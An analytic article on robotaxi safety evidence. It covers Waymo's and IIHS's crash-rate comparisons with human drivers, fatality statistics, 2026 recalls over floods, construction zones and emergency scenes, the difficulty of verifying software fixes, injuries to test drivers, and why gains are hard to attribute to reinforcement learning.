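Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. By the end of June, Waymo had reached 271.3 million. It compares its crash rates per million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
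|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Waymo also had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers.

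The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven, and they exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely between districts. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report to the police. It doesn't adjust the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy an airbag, so those two comparisons are probably slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

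The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it measures what happens when Waymo's cars replace the driving people actually do, but it doesn't show whether the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo would like to make that comparison too, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

### Which crashes to compare

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison of robotaxi and human crashes. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), fail to report around half of all crashes. Waymo adjusts for this by adding missing crashes to the human count, whereas IIHS removed minor crashes from the robotaxi count.

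Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which the automation wasn't driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting the car. They also dropped two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.
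3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79.

Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any case without that agreement. To be conservative, they counted every "maybe" as a "yes".

Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%.

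The result depends heavily on the judgement in the third step about which incidents count. Waymo's rate would have been 88% below the human rate if Teoh and colleagues had counted only the 25 definite cases, and 83% above it if they had counted all 372 incidents in driverless operation. The second comparison would be unfair because people don't call the police about every scratch. There is some evidence that the researchers judged consistently, since the federal records mention police involvement in 68% of the incidents marked yes and 16% of those marked no.

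The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about the same as the human rate, but that comparison is based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into them from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one, but that difference could be due to chance.

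The injury rate is harder to interpret because 31 of the 64 cars were empty, and a crash that would have hurt a driver can't hurt anyone in an empty car. Empty cars probably aren't the main reason for Waymo's low injury rate, though, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes.

Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in both studies, but the two human baselines differ widely. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27 for the whole surrounding urban area. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold gap. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo's focus on the dense districts where its cars operate. That focus is reasonable, but it makes the estimated benefit depend heavily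 on a model of where people crash.

Waymo's injury rate is 55% lower than the human average even in a deliberately harsh comparison. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 counts every alleged injury, while IIHS's human average of 1.49 across all the cities counts only police-reported ones. The exact percentage is uncertain, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Its most severe category, which would include any fatal crashes, contains three crashes.

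In the IIHS data, human drivers in the studied cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. As a rough benchmark, it would produce about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Zero fatal crashes over that distance would be clear evidence of an improvement over human drivers, though two could still be due to luck.

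Waymo had no fatal crashes during the IIHS study. At the human rate it would have had only about one in 50 million miles, so a count of zero is very weak evidence about its fatal crash risk.

Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar dangers, and getting it didn't require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. But the test includes only crashes that people have already had, so it can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only a robotaxi would cause.

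*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) concluded in January that we don't know. That now looks too sceptical for injuries in Waymo's cities, but it is still right for deaths and for companies that don't publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without the distance driven.

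### Dangerous driving without a crash

Crash statistics leave out very dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. Recalls give some idea of these events.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio and reports no injuries. The car perceived the hazard well enough and took a standard precaution by slowing down, but that doesn't help when the right response is to stop.

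Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from high-speed roads that might be flooded, but it did not teach them to handle floods. Engineers were still working on a final fix.

Construction zones have been a more persistent problem. On April 19, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, eight days after another had done the same. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes a Bay Area couple who said they were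 riding in a Waymo when it sped through a construction zone with police following.

This recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25. In November, California barred its cars from the state's freeways because of repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. It then filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

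Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem at an emergency scene. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox car that drove into heavy smoke at a fire with no cones around it. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. Zoox found no other such event, but it recalled all 105 of its vehicles and updated their software. A week earlier, the top US vehicle safety official had complained of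 a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

These failures are consistent with the crash figures. Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study both leave out freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. Floods and fire scenes are so rare that a system could handle all of them badly and still have a low overall crash rate.

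### Fixes and new versions

Rare faults are hard to find, and their repairs are hard to verify, because both tasks take many miles of driving. If a fault appears once in five million miles, the fleet must drive 15 million miles after the repair without a repeat before engineers can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen at all.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo finished a software fix that November. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*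 reports Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

It is also unclear after each update how well the old record applies to the new software. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few for each. This is common practice in vehicle safety research, and it is reasonable if each version drives much like the last. But Waymo put out at least two driverless releases within eleven weeks in 2025. Its cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter. Even if one version drove all those miles without a death, that would only show that its death rate was below about six per 100 million miles, nearly six times the national figure.

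Many cars in a fleet that runs one policy can also fail at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently. Seven Waymo cars, for example, entered closed lanes on a single day. The formula for clean records assumes independent trials, so if hundreds of cars would respond to an unusual situation in the same way, a million miles of ordinary driving provide less reassurance about that situation than the formula implies.

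### The cost of testing

Comparisons of driverless cars also leave out the harm that happens while a human is still supervising. The worst known case is Uber's fatal crash in 2018. Teoh and colleagues say that crash was enough to shut down Uber's programme, and that a 2023 crash in San Francisco was enough to shut down Cruise's. In the San Francisco crash, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

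Test drivers get hurt more often than these cases suggest. The news site TechCrunch examined federal workplace records and found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Most came from sudden braking or swerving, which caused sprains and whiplash. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

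Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that injuries rose as the companies, especially Waymo, expanded into new cities and drove more test miles. Without the number of miles or hours, we can't tell whether testing became more dangerous or just more common, and we can't compare the risk with that of an ordinary driving job.

These injuries don't appear in Waymo's crash comparison, which counts only driverless miles and only crashes in which something touched the car. A reinforcement learning agent would also ignore them if its cost function counted only collisions, because slamming on the brakes would carry no penalty. A safety filter that relies on emergency braking may protect a cyclist but injure the person in the driver's seat.

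Better crash records would make the risk easier to measure. Since June 2025, federal reporting rules have used damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, which should remove many trivial incidents from the data. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a human was supervising. They also want one record per crash and standard descriptions of damage, since reading every account by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

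### Whose success is it?

Even perfect crash records wouldn't show whether reinforcement learning makes cars safer. On its safety page, Waymo explains in detail how it counts crashes, but not how it trained the software. It includes simulated driving in the system's experience without explaining what the software learned from it. Waymo's researchers used reinforcement learning in BC-SAC, but the company's robotaxis may not use that method.

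Much of a robotaxi's safety also comes from outside its driving policy. Waymo relied on weather controls and maps to address flooding. For construction zones, it changed the software and the way it plans around closures, and gave remote staff more ability to help. If incidents fall after several changes like these, nobody outside the company can tell which change caused the drop.

The failures are just as hard to attribute. A vehicle could give one hazard too much priority over another because of a badly chosen reward, imitation of human drivers, or a rule an engineer wrote. In the 2026 recall reports on floods, construction zones and smoke, the field for the defect's cause is blank.

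A company could test whether a change in training affects injury crashes by running two versions of its software that differed only in their training, and assigning trips to them at random. At Waymo's present rate of injury crashes, each version would need about 70 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting that one had half as many crashes as the other. Waymo could drive both versions that far in less than nine months. If the difference were only 20%, each version would need more than 500 million miles, and the experiment would take about five years.
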